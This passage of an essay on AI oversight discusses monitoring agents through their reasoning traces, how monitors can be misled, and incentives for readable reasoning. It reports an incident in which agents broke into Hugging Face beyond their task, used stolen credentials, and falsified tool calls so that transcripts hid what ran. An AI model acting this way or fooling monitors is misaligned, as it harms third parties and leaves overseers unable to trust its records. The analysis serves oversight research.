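*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests how reliable monitors are, uses typical instructions. The monitor must audit "a student's reasoning process and final response" and return only a small structured record, with a field for whether it detected misbehaviour. A longer version of the instructions also asks for the type of misbehaviour, its severity and quotations as evidence.

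The program that receives the monitor's verdict can reject any reply except a yes or no, so an instruction in the trace can't pass through the monitor to the payment tool. If the monitor detects no misbehaviour, the program should leave the action check's decision unchanged. At worst, the trace can then cause the monitor to raise a false alarm or miss real misbehaviour, and a miss leaves the company no worse off than if it had no monitor. Quotations need more care because they show the agent's own words to the person handling the alert. The program can confirm that each quotation appears in the trace and display it under a heading such as "The agent wrote".

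Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that a monitor can be misled by what it reads.

A company that gives both the actions and the reasoning to a single monitor can break the one-sided rule by accident, because the monitor makes one overall judgment, and reassuring reasoning can cancel the suspicion that the actions would have raised. This seems to have happened with the monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning. The remedy is to use two monitors, either of which can raise the alarm. One judges the actions without seeing the reasoning, and the other checks the reasoning for warning signs. Two monitors cost more to run, and their false alarms add up.

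### Incentives to keep traces readable

All of this assumes that traces stay readable, which is largely up to the model's developer. If the people who build agents stop valuing traces, the developer may see little reason to keep them readable.

Training on reasoning traces can make them less useful for oversight. Developers sometimes want to grade the reasoning itself, a practice called process supervision, for example to make it shorter or remove offensive content. But a model that loses reward for writing "the other account has no hold" may stop writing it and still use the account. Training only on final answers can have a similar but weaker effect on the reasoning, because the same model produces both. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing traces to users, since complaints about ugly traces could push developers to make them look safe.

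The other way is to move the reasoning into internal computation that nobody can read. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the looped design in OpenAI's Astra can make models considerably more efficient, at a time when many businesses complain about cost. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring traces and that strengthening this monitoring is a core research goal. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

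It is harder to say how much the architects' choices matter. OpenAI has a reason to keep traces readable even if no customer asks, because it uses them for monitoring. But a customer who never reads traces won't pay more for a model that has good ones, and a competitor with cheaper, opaque reasoning may win the contract. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end this visibility into models' reasoning.

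Not letting a reasoning trace authorize actions might slightly improve developers' incentives. If a clean trace could release a payment, a developer whose model was blocked more often than a rival's would have a direct reason to train it to write cleaner traces. Under the one-sided rule, a clean trace doesn't get an action approved, but an alarming one still delays it. Customers who complain about false alarms would therefore still push developers to train for cleaner traces.

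Some proposals rely on regulators or independent verification rather than on customers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, companies report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office under Europe's code of practice for AI. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, proposes independently verified reports on how much hidden sequential reasoning a company's models can do. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released products. Outsiders could interview employees instead of seeing the designs, and employees could also report concerns to them directly.

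Always putting readable traces first could also be a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum and Korbak and colleagues both accept that process supervision might make models safer, and that a large gain in alignment could be worth a small loss in monitorability. A developer should at least measure both effects before deciding.

### False assurance

Overseers could instead rely on traces too much. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model can do harmful reasoning in its activations while its trace looks benign, and that monitoring may then create a false sense of safety.

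The invented payment figures show how this could happen. Suppose a new version of the agent still makes 100 bad payments but reveals 5% of them instead of 60%. The monitor then correctly flags 5 instead of 60. On a manager's chart, misbehaviour would appear to fall by more than 90%, even though the agent makes just as many bad payments and only reveals fewer of them. Nobody may have intended that change. The UK AI Security Institute similarly warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the properties it depends on. A company can guard against this by regularly testing how many known problems its monitor still catches.

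A developer needs more than a good detection rate to argue from traces that a system is safe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. To base one on traces, a developer would have to keep the reasoning readable, or translate it reliably, and establish that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing anything down. According to the roadmap, this first requires significant technical advances. The second condition is harder to meet with Astra because it can solve longer problems without written steps.

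*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on Astra's system card, argues that OpenAI has no promising backup if reasoning traces stop being useful, though it notes the company is investing in other methods. draganover reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond trace monitoring.

A company can address the two worries separately. It can keep reading traces, because they sometimes reveal things that actions don't, but decide what the agent may do without relying on them. Under this one-sided rule, a clean trace doesn't earn the agent any extra permissions, though a tired reviewer may still feel reassured by one.

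### Reconstructing an incident

Traces may be most useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators have more time and can compare them with other records. The Hugging Face break-in is the largest test of this so far. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning.

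The test had asked each agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness, and many of these tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers themselves, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Their reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and that they knew the attack was outside their task. Someone who saw only the break-in would probably guess that they wanted to steal the answers, but securing the answers better would not have stopped them from wanting to learn about the scorer.

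The agents' messages alone would have revealed some of this. Still, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

The record of actions was also unreliable. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. Henry concludes that a monitor reading what agents write is reading text they were already trying to edit. METR's findings support a narrower conclusion, that the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. In one transcript, an agent noted in its reasoning that a falsified call had worked. The strong form of the stance, which relies only on tool calls and results, would have discarded the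 reasoning that these agents left alone.

The falsified calls that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. A company can reduce this risk by keeping its most important records where the agent can't reach them. For example, the bank's record of where the $420 went doesn't depend on the agent's transcript.

The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the first reviewing agent did not plainly call this deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the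 change. None of those agents had any authority over Hugging Face's code, so the second reviewer made much the same mistake as the invoice agent that wrote "approved".

Investigators should have more than transcripts to work from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, investigators couldn't query the main model because the company had deactivated it after the incident. Anthropic's researchers could replay the Claude incidents. An investigator who can't rerun the model can only compare a trace with other records.

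### Can an untrusted trace serve as a record?

Someone also has to be accountable when AI causes damage. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that advances in what AI can do must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. The article opens with the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that an Anthropic agent submitted to a real police department.

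A trace without authority can still be evidence in a dispute, but how much it can prove depends on the question:

| Question about the payment | What the trace can contribute | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the money go? | Very little | The bank's record |
| Did anyone approve the new account? | Nothing, if the agent merely says so | The employee's messages and the supplier's record |
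| Had the agent received the information about the hold? | Some support, if it mentions the hold | The log of tool results |
| Did the agent overlook the hold or get round it? | Possibly the only direct evidence | Replays with the same model, if it is still available |
| Could the company have seen a warning? | Strong evidence, if the company stored the trace | Records of alerts and who read them |

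The fourth question can matter a great deal. If the agent overlooked the hold, the company might look for a confusing record or a weak model. If the agent bypassed the hold on purpose, the developer may have a training problem that affects every customer. The payment and the tool results could be identical in both cases. A trace containing "the other account has no hold" would suggest that the agent acted on purpose, although the trace might be wrong about the cause. If the trace contained only "approved", it would not help distinguish the two explanations.

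The trace doesn't have to be true to help answer the last question. Legal responsibility often depends on what someone knew or should have known, and courts commonly distinguish between using a statement to prove that it is true and using it to show that someone was warned. If the agent wrote in its stored reasoning for three weeks that it was getting around holds, the company had a warning available, whether or not the agent described its motives correctly.

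These uses require a genuine and complete trace. The signature discussed earlier can show that nobody has changed the text, but a company also has to keep the whole trace, with the tool results and the model version that produced it. A provider's summary would be a weaker record because it might omit an important remark. Keeping everything conflicts with the privacy rules that restrict who may read a trace, so the company would have to decide before an incident who can open the records and for what purpose.
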